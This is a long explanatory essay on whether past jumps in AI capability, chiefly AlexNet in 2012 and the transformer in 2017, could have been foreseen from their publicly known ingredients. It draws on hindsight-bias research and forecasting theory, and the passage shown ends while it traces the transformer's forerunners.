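# Could past jumps in AI capability have been foreseen from their ingredients?

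## The question and how to judge foresight

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved partly in small steps and partly in jumps. A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the previous trend, or that surprised most specialists at the time. Several of the largest jumps since 2012 came when researchers combined ingredients that others had developed separately, such as a kind of chip, a collection of data, a mathematical method or a piece of software. The ingredients had often been publicly known for years, which raises the question of whether anyone could have used them to foresee the jump. The answer matters because a future jump may bring a dangerous capability, such as real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and governments and companies would like some warning.

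The parts of a breakthrough tend to look obvious in hindsight, though they mostly did not at the time. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The contest's founder, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, was incredulous because most of the field regarded neural networks as a "dusty artifact", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The specialists may have missed something they should have seen, or the parts may look obvious only because everybody now knows how they fit together.

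### Neural networks and what goes into them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights or parameters. Its "neurons" are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, computes a weighted average of them and passes a result to the next layer. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit.

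Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error L (how far the output lies from the right answer) and changes every weight w slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and η is a small step size. For a long time it was hard to find the gradients of weights deep inside the network, where a change affects the output in complicated ways. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, computes these gradients by starting at the last layer and working backwards with the chain rule of calculus. The computer then repeats the cycle over thousands to trillions of examples.

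AI capability depends on four kinds of ingredient: hardware, data, algorithms and tools. Hardware is the chips that do the arithmetic, and a model's compute is the number of operations they perform to train it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Data are the examples a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, such as backpropagation or a particular layout of the layers. Tools are the supporting software and services, such as a platform that lets programmers use a graphics chip for other work. Each kind limits how useful the others are. A fast chip is wasted if the dataset is tiny or if the chip has no software to connect it to the data, and a huge dataset is wasted if the chip is too slow to get through it or no method can learn from it.

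The strength of such limits can be partly measured. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small text-predicting networks of two designs: the LSTM, which was standard until about 2017, and the transformer, on which today's language models are based. They compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same error. For a lenient target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the transformer. For a stricter target, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much, and they estimated the gap at roughly 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. A test on a small machine would therefore have shown only a fraction of the transformer's advantage at larger scale.

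Ingredients can also overlap. When the same team tested a set of improvements one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. These networks had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for larger ones rely on extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that researchers came up with algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Either way, a test of one ingredient on its own, or at small scale, is a poor guide to its effect when combined with others.

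### New technologies as combinations

This is a special case of a general argument about technology that the economist W. Brian Arthur made in the 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*. Arthur argued that people always make new technologies out of existing ones, and that the new ones then become building blocks for others. *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, also by Arthur, gives the example of satellite navigation, which combined satellites, computer chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks.

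So a part can be nearly useless alone and very useful in combination with others. Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from the book, describes how this happened with the triode. In the early 1900s the inventor Lee de Forest put a third electrode into a vacuum tube, hoping that it would amplify weak radio signals, but it did not. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with other standard parts and got a working amplifier. Slightly different circuits produced the pure radio waves that broadcasting needed and, later, the switches of early computers. An engineer who tested the tube alone in 1910 and found it useless as an amplifier would have been right. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article argues that the same was true of AlexNet, where the sceptics were right about the components but only the combination worked.

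Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak also built a small artificial world to watch this process happen. Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution* describes how the computer began with a single primitive logic circuit and a wish-list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. At each step it wired existing circuits together at random. Most results were useless, but the computer kept any that matched an item on the list as new building blocks. After about 250,000 steps, some runs had produced a circuit that correctly adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10^177,554 circuits have the same number of inputs and outputs, so a blind search for this one would never have found it. The complex circuits depended on simpler ones, and never appeared when Arthur and Polak took the intermediate functions off the list.

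The timing in these runs matters most for foresight. Long stretches passed with almost no progress, then a key circuit appeared (for example, a full adder after 32,000 steps) and several more followed quickly. The order differed from run to run, and in each run some of the complicated circuits never appeared. An observer who understood the system perfectly could have said that adders were likely to appear, but with little idea of when. The analogy is limited because human inventors do not wire things together at random.

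*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) examined 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients between them, and found that a cook with a third of the ingredients could still make only 597, about 1%. The chance that a recipe with s ingredients can still be made is roughly (1/3)^s, so the number of one-ingredient dishes falls threefold, the number of two-ingredient dishes falls ninefold, and almost no elaborate dishes remain. As a cook adds ingredients, the recipes that need the most therefore become possible late, and then in a rush. An ingredient's usefulness also depends on how many others the cook has. Cayenne appears in more recipes than cocoa in the full kitchen (7,950 against 4,801), but cocoa is more useful in the small kitchen because cayenne tends to go into dishes with many other ingredients.

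None of this amounts to a method of prediction. Arthur writes that future technologies will derive from present ones, "though we cannot say exactly how". Knowing that the next dish will use some of 381 known ingredients is little help when there are about 10^115 ways to choose among them. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, adds that most new technologies never become building blocks for anything else. Arthur also concedes that it is partly "a matter of taste" which earlier technologies count as the parents of a new one, so a historian who already knows the outcome can always draw up a list of ingredients that leads neatly to it.

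### Four questions and three kinds of statement

Arguments about whether a breakthrough was foreseeable often run together four separate questions:

1. Did the parts exist?
2. Did anyone propose combining them?
3. Did anyone predict how large the effect would be?
4. Did anyone predict when it would come?

A yes to the question about parts is a fact about the world and doesn't show that anyone had foresight. The other three questions concern what people wrote or said, and it helps to sort those statements by how much each one commits its author to. In a hypothetical example, household robots learn to fold laundry in 2030, and a search of older writing finds three statements from 2026.

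A component flag is a statement, made in advance, that one ingredient will matter. An example is "Cheap fingertips that can sense pressure will be very important for robots." This correctly identifies an ingredient but not the skill robots would gain from it, so it would have been equally true if they had learned a different skill, such as picking strawberries.

A combination flag is a prediction that particular ingredients, put together, would produce a particular ability: "Pressure-sensing fingertips, joined to a neural network trained on videos of housework, would let a robot fold laundry." This is much harder to get right by accident, and a reader in 2026 could have acted on it, for example by watching for the first team to have both ingredients.

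A dated forecast specifies an ability and a time, so anyone can score it later. An example is "By the end of 2030, a robot on sale to the public will fold a mixed basket of twenty garments in a home it has never seen."

Having one of these kinds of foresight doesn't imply having the others. A forecaster can get the date right by extending a trend line without considering the ingredients, and an engineer can describe the right combination without knowing whether it will take three years or thirty. Someone who flagged the combination might also have misjudged the size of the jump, expecting only a robot that can sometimes handle towels. So for each case we should ask what ability the author had in mind, as well as which ingredients.

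### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how likely it had looked beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the classic experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage described poor British tactics, brave Gurkha fighters and hard terrain, but left out the result. The "Before" group read only this passage. Four "After" groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes in light of the passage.

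The Before group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The effect also appeared when the reported outcome was false. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the Before group. Across six runs of the experiment, covering four events, reading that an outcome had happened raised the probability assigned to it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

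Fischhoff also asked how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale, and found that knowing the ending changed which causes seemed to matter. This result is perhaps the more worrying one for a history of ingredients. In one run, the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 when no ending was given, 5.78 among students told the British had won, and 4.11 among those told the Gurkhas had won.

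The effect persisted when Fischhoff told a new set of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points too high. Other students, asked to guess the answers of people who did not know the ending, guessed 8.7 points too high. Fischhoff and a co-author also tested memory. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events, then weeks or months later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

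Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. A 2021 study with 890 participants found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two later studies failed to replicate it. One of these, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a Brazilian study by Seda and colleagues with 431 participants, found an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when it pooled all its comparisons. The size of the effect in this set-up is therefore uncertain, though researchers have found the bias in many other settings, including labour disputes and medical diagnosis. Even a small bias is reason to check claims of foresight against what people wrote at the time.

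### Why remembered prophets mislead

Old documents correct for faulty memory but not for selection. After any surprise, journalists and historians look for someone who predicted it, and with enough people making predictions they will usually find one. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, and many who do are overreacting to whatever they have just seen. Denrell and Fang tested this on years of professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Denrell's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), the forecasters who stayed close to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those with one or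 two spectacular contrarian successes were wrong more often than not. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports that Fang applies the same warning to people who once picked out a disruptive technology.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) isolates the mechanism in a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and luck. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the perfect forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an average miss of 1.16 against 1.35. Luck pushed most of those outcomes upwards, so a forecaster who always aims too high tends to be closer to them.

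Lerch and colleagues point out that the solution is to sort cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For AI, that means checking the combinations people expected, including those that came late or never. If we looked only at breakthroughs that happened, a researcher who predicted one every year would have a dated prediction for each.

### The rule for what counts

For every jump, only a document reliably dated before the event counts as foresight. It may be a paper, a recorded talk, a blog post or an entry in a forecasting contest. Later recollections, including those of the people who did the work, can help explain motives and doubts, but they are presented as recollections and don't count as predictions.

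The rule is strict and errs towards undercounting foresight. Companies keep their plans to themselves, and a scientist who privately expected a result and spent three years working towards it may have left no public record of that expectation. If no document predicted a jump, someone may still have foreseen it, but outsiders, who are the ones who need a warning, would have found none even if they had read everything in print.

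## Image recognition in 2012

The ImageNet contest, which Fei-Fei Li started in 2010, tested how well computer programs could name the object in a photograph. Each team received about 1.2 million training photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories such as red fox and water bottle. The team's program then made five guesses for each of a set of new photographs. The top-5 error rate is the share of these photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

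Six teams entered in 2012. Five got between 26.2% and 34.5% of the photographs wrong. The sixth, from the University of Toronto, consisted of Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their neural network, AlexNet, got about 16% wrong.

Some accounts put AlexNet's error at 15.3% and others at 16.4%, and both are correct. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error of 18.2% for a single network and 16.4% when the predictions of five similar networks were averaged. Adding two more networks to the average reduced the error to 15.3%, but the team had first trained those two on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, before adapting them to the contest's 1,000. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014),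 the organisers' paper, lists the 15.3% score separately because it relied on this extra data. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used only the contest's data and scored 26.2%, so the fair comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%. Chance cannot explain the gap, as the 99.9% confidence intervals run from 16.0% to 16.8% and from 25.7% to 26.7%.

### How large the jump was

The size of the jump depends on how fast the error was falling already. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* converts the result into years of progress at the earlier pace:

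jump in years = (gain since the last winner ÷ earlier gain per year) − 1

The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in 2012. That would have taken 3.9 years at the previous year's rate, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead of the trend. But each point is probably harder to gain when the error is already low, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which put AlexNet 4 years ahead, and with its reciprocal, which put it 6 years ahead. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years.

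This finding is fragile. The estimate of the earlier pace rests on two years of data, and AI Impacts concedes that the shape of the trend before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous". The organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories before the 2011 contest and 90 before the 2012 one, so the task differed somewhat from year to year.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran AlexNet on the 2010 test images, which removes the problem of changing categories. On those images, the best error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.7% in 2011 and then to 17.0% with AlexNet, which makes the jump slightly smaller. The jump is much larger when compared with the progress of older methods between 2010 and 2012, which is another reasonable baseline. AlexNet's best rival in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods improved by only 2 percentage points over those two years, or 1 point a year.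 We can measure the jump by how long they would have needed, at that pace, to close the gap with AlexNet.

| Baseline | Error rate | Logarithm of error | Reciprocal of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners, 2010 to 2011 (AI Impacts) | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Best results on the 2010 test images | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| AlexNet's rivals, 2010 to 2012 | 10 years | 13 years | 17 years |

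The figures in the last row are probably too high. The 2011 winner's error rate rose from 25.8% to 27.1% in 2012, which may mean that the new categories were harder and that older methods were improving faster than their scores suggest. Still, one extra year of data changes the estimated discontinuity from well under ten years of progress to well over ten. AI Impacts' result is better read as showing that two years of data cannot reveal a very large discontinuity than as evidence that progress was smooth.

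Progress also sped up in 2012, which a test for a single leap does not capture. Relative to the year before, the winning error fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, when it reached 6.7%. The vast majority of entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, as AlexNet did. AlexNet was therefore the start of a faster trend, and the largest proportional drop came two years later.

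### The ingredients and what they were for

Most of AlexNet's ingredients were first developed for other purposes. Schmidhuber (2021) traces backpropagation, for example, to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa about how rounding errors accumulate in a computer's calculations. The essay, *2011*, is about that year's contests. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland built a rival to AlexNet, so the essay is partisan about who deserves credit, but its dates for the older work are useful.

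AlexNet's basic design, the convolutional network, goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979. Fukushima wanted a model that could recognise a pattern wherever it appeared in an image. In 1987 Alex Waibel trained a related network with backpropagation to recognise speech sounds. Yann LeCun then developed convolutional networks for reading handwriting. Banks were using LeCun's system by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

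The first layer of a convolutional network consists of small filters, each of which is a grid of weights. The computer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the pixels underneath by the filter's weights and adds up the results. A filter for vertical edges therefore gives a high number wherever there is a vertical edge. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones and detect larger patterns. Because each filter is used across the whole image, the network needs far fewer weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights in total. If each neuron in that layer had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need about 44 billion.

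The hardware came from video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, for example to draw different parts of a screen. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers run other kinds of computation on its GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use GPUs for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. According to Understanding AI, he was not specifically thinking about neural networks, and demand for CUDA was low at first. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, so an analyst using them to forecast AI progress would have seen interest decline right up to the breakthrough.

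ImageNet also had little to do with neural networks. Li had noticed that vision programs of all kinds did better with larger and more varied training data, and wanted a dataset that covered every kind of object people commonly see. The categories came from WordNet, a database of about 140,000 words. Li and a graduate student, Jia Deng, calculated that a team of undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. Li then learned of Mechanical Turk, which Amazon had launched a couple of years earlier to let customers hire people around the world for small online tasks. Using it cut the work to two years. Li's team released ImageNet in 2009, after paying three people to look at each of its 14 million images. The largest labelled image collection of its time thus depended on a service that a list of advances in AI would probably have left out.

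The last two ingredients were training methods, one of which was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Older networks passed each neuron's output through an S-shaped curve, which flattens out when the input is large. Where the curve is flat, the gradient is close to zero, so the weights hardly change and training is slow. The ReLU instead uses f(x) = max(0, x), which keeps rising for all positive inputs. Krizhevsky and colleagues took it from a 2010 paper in which Vinod Nair and Hinton had used it to improve a different kind of network, and Schmidhuber traces it to Fukushima in 1969. On a small image dataset, a network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than one with the S-shaped curve.

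Dropout is a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. For each training image, the computer switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012) presented dropout as a general remedy and tested it on handwritten digits, speech, news articles and photographs.

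### Whether dropout was needed

The July paper includes an early version of AlexNet, tested on the 2010 ImageNet images. The test used a stricter measure, top-1 error, which counts only the program's first guess. The best older method had an error of 45.7%, while the network had an error of 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it.

The network with dropout also had two additional large layers. Hinton and colleagues had left these out of the other network because they caused serious overfitting and made its results worse, but with dropout they made the results much better. A researcher who had tested the layers only without dropout would have been right to discard them, much like the engineer who tested de Forest's triode without the rest of the circuit.

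Schmidhuber argues that dropout didn't matter much, and that neither it nor ReLU is really required to win vision contests. He thinks the only important task at the time was using GPUs to train convolutional networks much faster. He also regards dropout as a variant of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990.

The disagreement affects how long the jump had been possible before anyone made it. If dropout was necessary, it was the last ingredient to become available, and the Toronto team used it within months of inventing it. If fast training was enough, all the ingredients were in place by January 2011, when Schmidhuber's team described a fast convolutional network for GPUs and the contest's data were already public. The ability would then have been an overhang, possible with existing ingredients but not yet achieved, for more than a year and a half. The July figures support the Toronto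 account, at least for ImageNet, since the network without dropout would have lost to the best older method by about 3 points. But a team without dropout might have found another way to limit overfitting.

### A thousand times more parameters

AlexNet differed from LeCun's networks of the 1990s mainly in size. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

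Training a network of that size took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, in which time the computer went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times. Tests published between 2009 and 2011 found that one card could train large convolutional networks roughly 60 to 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Two cards running for five to six days amount to 10 to 12 card-days, so the same work on one processor would have taken between

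10 × 60 = 600 days, or 1.6 years, and

12 × 100 = 1,200 days, or 3.3 years.

Training one such network on a single processor would have taken about two to three years. The estimate is rough because it relies on speedups that other teams measured on other networks and mostly older graphics cards. At least one of those teams compared its card with a program that used a single processor core, and a well-written program using all the cores would have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, the contest entry averaged five such networks, which would have taken a single processor about 8 to 16 years to train, and the team also had to try many designs before settling on one.

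A rich company could have trained a network the size of AlexNet without graphics cards, but the cards made it affordable for a professor and two students. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion parameters, trained at Google by running 16,000 processor cores for three days. That is 48,000 core-days, at least 40 times the processor time in the estimate above.

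### Who flagged the combination

Several researchers had written about neural networks on graphics cards before 2012. Schmidhuber lists a 2004 program that ran a simple network 20 times faster and a 2006 program that ran a small convolutional network 4 times faster. Researchers tried more ambitious versions of the idea in 2009, after CUDA had made graphics cards easier to program.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported training up to 70 times faster on graphics processors than on a dual-core processor. They could train a network with 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks, at a time when comparable published networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They argued that larger models might bring "very significant performance benefits". Their target size was close to AlexNet's.

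However, Raina and colleagues expected those benefits from unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in data without labels, whereas AlexNet learned from labelled data. They were right about the chip and the scale, but expected them to be combined with a different learning method. A reader who acted on their paper would have collected unlabelled images and had no particular reason to watch ImageNet.

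Hinton's advice from the same year is better known. After training a speech-recognition network with CUDA, he told about a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. This is at most a component flag, because it concerned one ingredient and came from work on speech. The speech work dates from 2009, but the story of the advice is a recollection Hinton gave to the *New Yorker* many years later, so it doesn't count as a prediction here.

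The first clear sign that large convolutional networks, graphics cards and large image datasets could be combined came in December 2009. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times faster on a graphics card than on a CPU. In one of their largest tests, a training pass took 34 milliseconds per image instead of 3.75 seconds. They said they aimed to use several cards and apply large convolutional networks to datasets of high-resolution natural images, which is roughly what the Toronto team did three years later.

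Scherer and Behnke proposed the combination but did not predict how large the effect would be or when it would come. They called it a "largely unexplored question" whether convolutional networks could sort objects in high-resolution photographs at all. Their test used 24,300 greyscale training images.

Dan Cireşan, who worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory, came closer still with Meier and other colleagues in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). Their GPU program ran 10 to 60 times faster than their CPU version. In January 2011 they wrote that their convolutional networks seemed to be the best image recognisers available, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size", and needed no unsupervised training beforehand. They had identified the chip, the algorithm and the right kind of data. Neither they nor Scherer and Behnke mentioned ImageNet, which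 had been public for over a year. Their hardest test used 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels wide, in ten categories.

Cireşan's network then won four contests in a row, on Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011 and on images of nerve cells and breast cancer tissue in 2012. The last win came in September 2012, shortly before the ImageNet result. On traffic signs, the network's error rate was 0.56%, compared with 1.69% for LeCun's team. The average human error rate was 1.16% according to Schmidhuber's 2021 account, or 1.19% according to his 2014 survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. The network made a sixth as many errors as the best method without neural networks, according to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

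These wins are the best evidence that an attentive outsider could have foreseen AlexNet, because they were public results in competitions that others had organised. But each concerned a narrow kind of image, and Schmidhuber's own survey describes the achievement as limited to "limited visual domains". A traffic sign has a standard shape and design, whereas ImageNet's photographs show a thousand kinds of object in any position and against any background. The Swiss laboratory doesn't appear among the ImageNet entrants of 2010 to 2012, so nobody had seen its network tried on the harder problem.

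### Why most specialists expected something else

Many of Li's colleagues doubted that such a large dataset would be of any use. In 2007 a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." When the dataset came out in 2009, the main vision conference gave it a poster rather than a talk. Eleven teams entered the first contest but only four the second, and the second winner improved on the first by just 2.4 points. Li recalls in her memoir that she wondered at this stage whether the critics had been right and ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

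They were right about the algorithms in the contest. The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features, such as formulas that summarise the direction of the edges around a point. The computer learned mainly how to sort the resulting numbers into categories. A million images were of limited help to these systems because their most important parts were fixed in advance.

Most vision researchers thought that designing features by hand was the proper way to work. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from the winning side, after the fact. The resistance was also not total, since Cireşan's team presented its network at a leading vision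 conference in July 2012. But the contest record supports the general picture, because every team in 2012 except Krizhevsky's still used hand-designed features.

Enthusiasts for neural networks disagreed about which combination of ingredients to pursue. Le and colleagues, like Raina's team before them, wanted to avoid the cost of labels. They trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, and it developed a neuron that responded to faces. After further training with labels, the network reached 15.8% accuracy on ImageNet's full set of 22,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best. Even Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they expected unsupervised training to help, and that they had left it out to keep their experiments simple.

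The Google result did persuade some people that scale mattered. In Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee wrote that raw computation was "now the key limiting factor for machine learning", after some twenty years in which faster machines had made little difference. The post is undated, but its author wrote it the week Le and colleagues presented their work at a 2012 conference. It mentions a talk on dropout that Hinton had given the day before, with no paper available yet, so it must date from around the start of July 2012. The author was right about compute and noticed dropout, but did not connect either with labelled images or the coming contest.

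The dropout paper appeared within days. It reported a record on the ImageNet contest's 2010 images, 3.3 points better than the previous best. Its readers therefore had good reason to expect the Toronto team to do well in that year's contest, and the margin suggested a comfortable win. The team then enlarged the network and reached an error rate of 37.5% on the same images, 8.2 points better than the best result before the dropout paper. It measured a gain of 1.7 points from spreading a larger network over a second graphics card and more than 1 point from randomly varying the colours of the training images. Both changes were ordinary engineering, done in a few months, and none of the earlier papers had predicted a lead that large.

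## The transformer in 2017

After AlexNet, researchers tried neural networks on many other problems, and by 2016 they had built some of the best translation systems with them. In June 2017 a team of eight at Google introduced the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a better way to translate English into German and French.

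Until then, most neural translation systems had been recurrent networks, often LSTMs, a type that dates from 1997. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, and after each word it updates a list of numbers that carries information forward. The more steps separate two words, the harder it is for the network to learn the connection between them. In the blog post *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), one of the eight, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I arrived at the bank after crossing the". The meaning of "bank" depends on whether the sentence ends with "road" or "river", and a recurrent network has to process every word in between before it can connect the two.

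### How self-attention works

A transformer instead compares every word directly with every other word, an operation known as self-attention. Take the phrase "the river bank". Each word starts as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network multiplies that vector by three grids of learned weights to produce three new vectors, called the word's query, key and value. To update the word "bank", the computer takes these steps:

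1. It compares the query of "bank" with the key of each word, by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A high total means a good match.
2. It divides each total by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. This gives the score s.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax formula: weight of word i = e^(s_i) ÷ (sum of e^(s_j) over all words j).
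4. It multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the query of "bank" is (2, 1), and the keys and values are as follows. Here d is 2, so step 2 divides by 1.41.

| Word | Key | Query × key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.045 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 0.768 | (0, 10) |
| bank | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.187 | (5, 5) |

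The result for "bank" is

0.045 × (0, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 10) + 0.187 × (5, 5) = (0.9, 8.6).

If the first number stands for money and the second for water, the value of "bank" was balanced at (5, 5), and the result is almost all water. The numbers in a real network rarely have such clear meanings, and there are more of them. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 per key.

The computer does this for all the words at once by stacking their queries, keys and values into three tables, Q, K and V:

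Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would suffer without the division by √d. Longer vectors tend to give larger totals, so the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word. The gradients would then be close to zero, the same problem that ReLUs solved for AlexNet.

The four steps don't depend on word order, so "bank river the" would give the same result. The transformer therefore adds a pattern of numbers, different for each position, to each word's starting vector. Each layer runs eight sets of comparisons side by side, each with its own weights, and combines the results. It then passes each word's result through a small ordinary network with ReLUs. Six such layers process the source sentence, and another six produce the translation.

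### Why it suits parallel chips

A recurrent network can't make full use of a GPU, because a 50-word sentence takes at least 50 steps and each step depends on the result of the one before. In self-attention, the 50 × 50 = 2,500 comparisons between words don't depend on each other, so the GPU can do them all at once.

Self-attention also needs less arithmetic than a recurrent network for ordinary sentences. For n words and vectors of length d, the work per layer grows roughly as n² × d for self-attention and n × d² for a recurrent network. With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, these formulas give 1.3 million and 13.1 million. The advantage disappears when the text has more words than the vectors have numbers, so long documents require a lot of computation.

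The speed gain is mainly in training. Because the training data contain the correct translation, the network can practise predicting all its words at once, while a mask keeps each prediction from using later words. When it translates a new sentence, it still produces one word at a time.

### The ingredients

All the major parts of the transformer were public before Vaswani and colleagues combined them. Most of the dates below come from the works they cite.

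| Ingredient | Public by | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 2012 | Less overfitting |
| Translation data | 2014 | 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs |
| Attention for translation | September 2014 | Weighted averages of the source words |
| Adam | 2015 | A training method that adapts the step size for each weight |
| Word pieces | 2015 | A way to build rare words out of common fragments |
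| Residual connections | 2016 | A shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train |
| Nvidia's P100 chip | April 2016 | Faster training |
| Attention without a recurrent network | June 2016 | Comparisons that a chip can do in parallel |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | Numbers of a similar size in every layer |

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. Earlier translation networks compressed each source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and they translated long sentences badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word and gave the network a new weighted average of them for each word it produced. BLEU scores measure how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On English to French, attention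 raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. An older system without neural networks still scored higher, at 33.3.

A year later, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a 5-point gain from attention on translation between English and German. Anyone following the field would have known by then that attention was valuable, but nearly everyone still used it on top of a recurrent network.

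The closest published forerunner of the transformer was a much smaller system described in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016), which removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. Jakob Uszkoreit, who later wrote the blog post, co-wrote the paper. The system judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It got 86.3% right with 382,000 weights, the same score as an LSTM-based system with 3.4 million. An optional step compared the words within each sentence with one another, as self-attention does, and raised accuracy to 86.8%.

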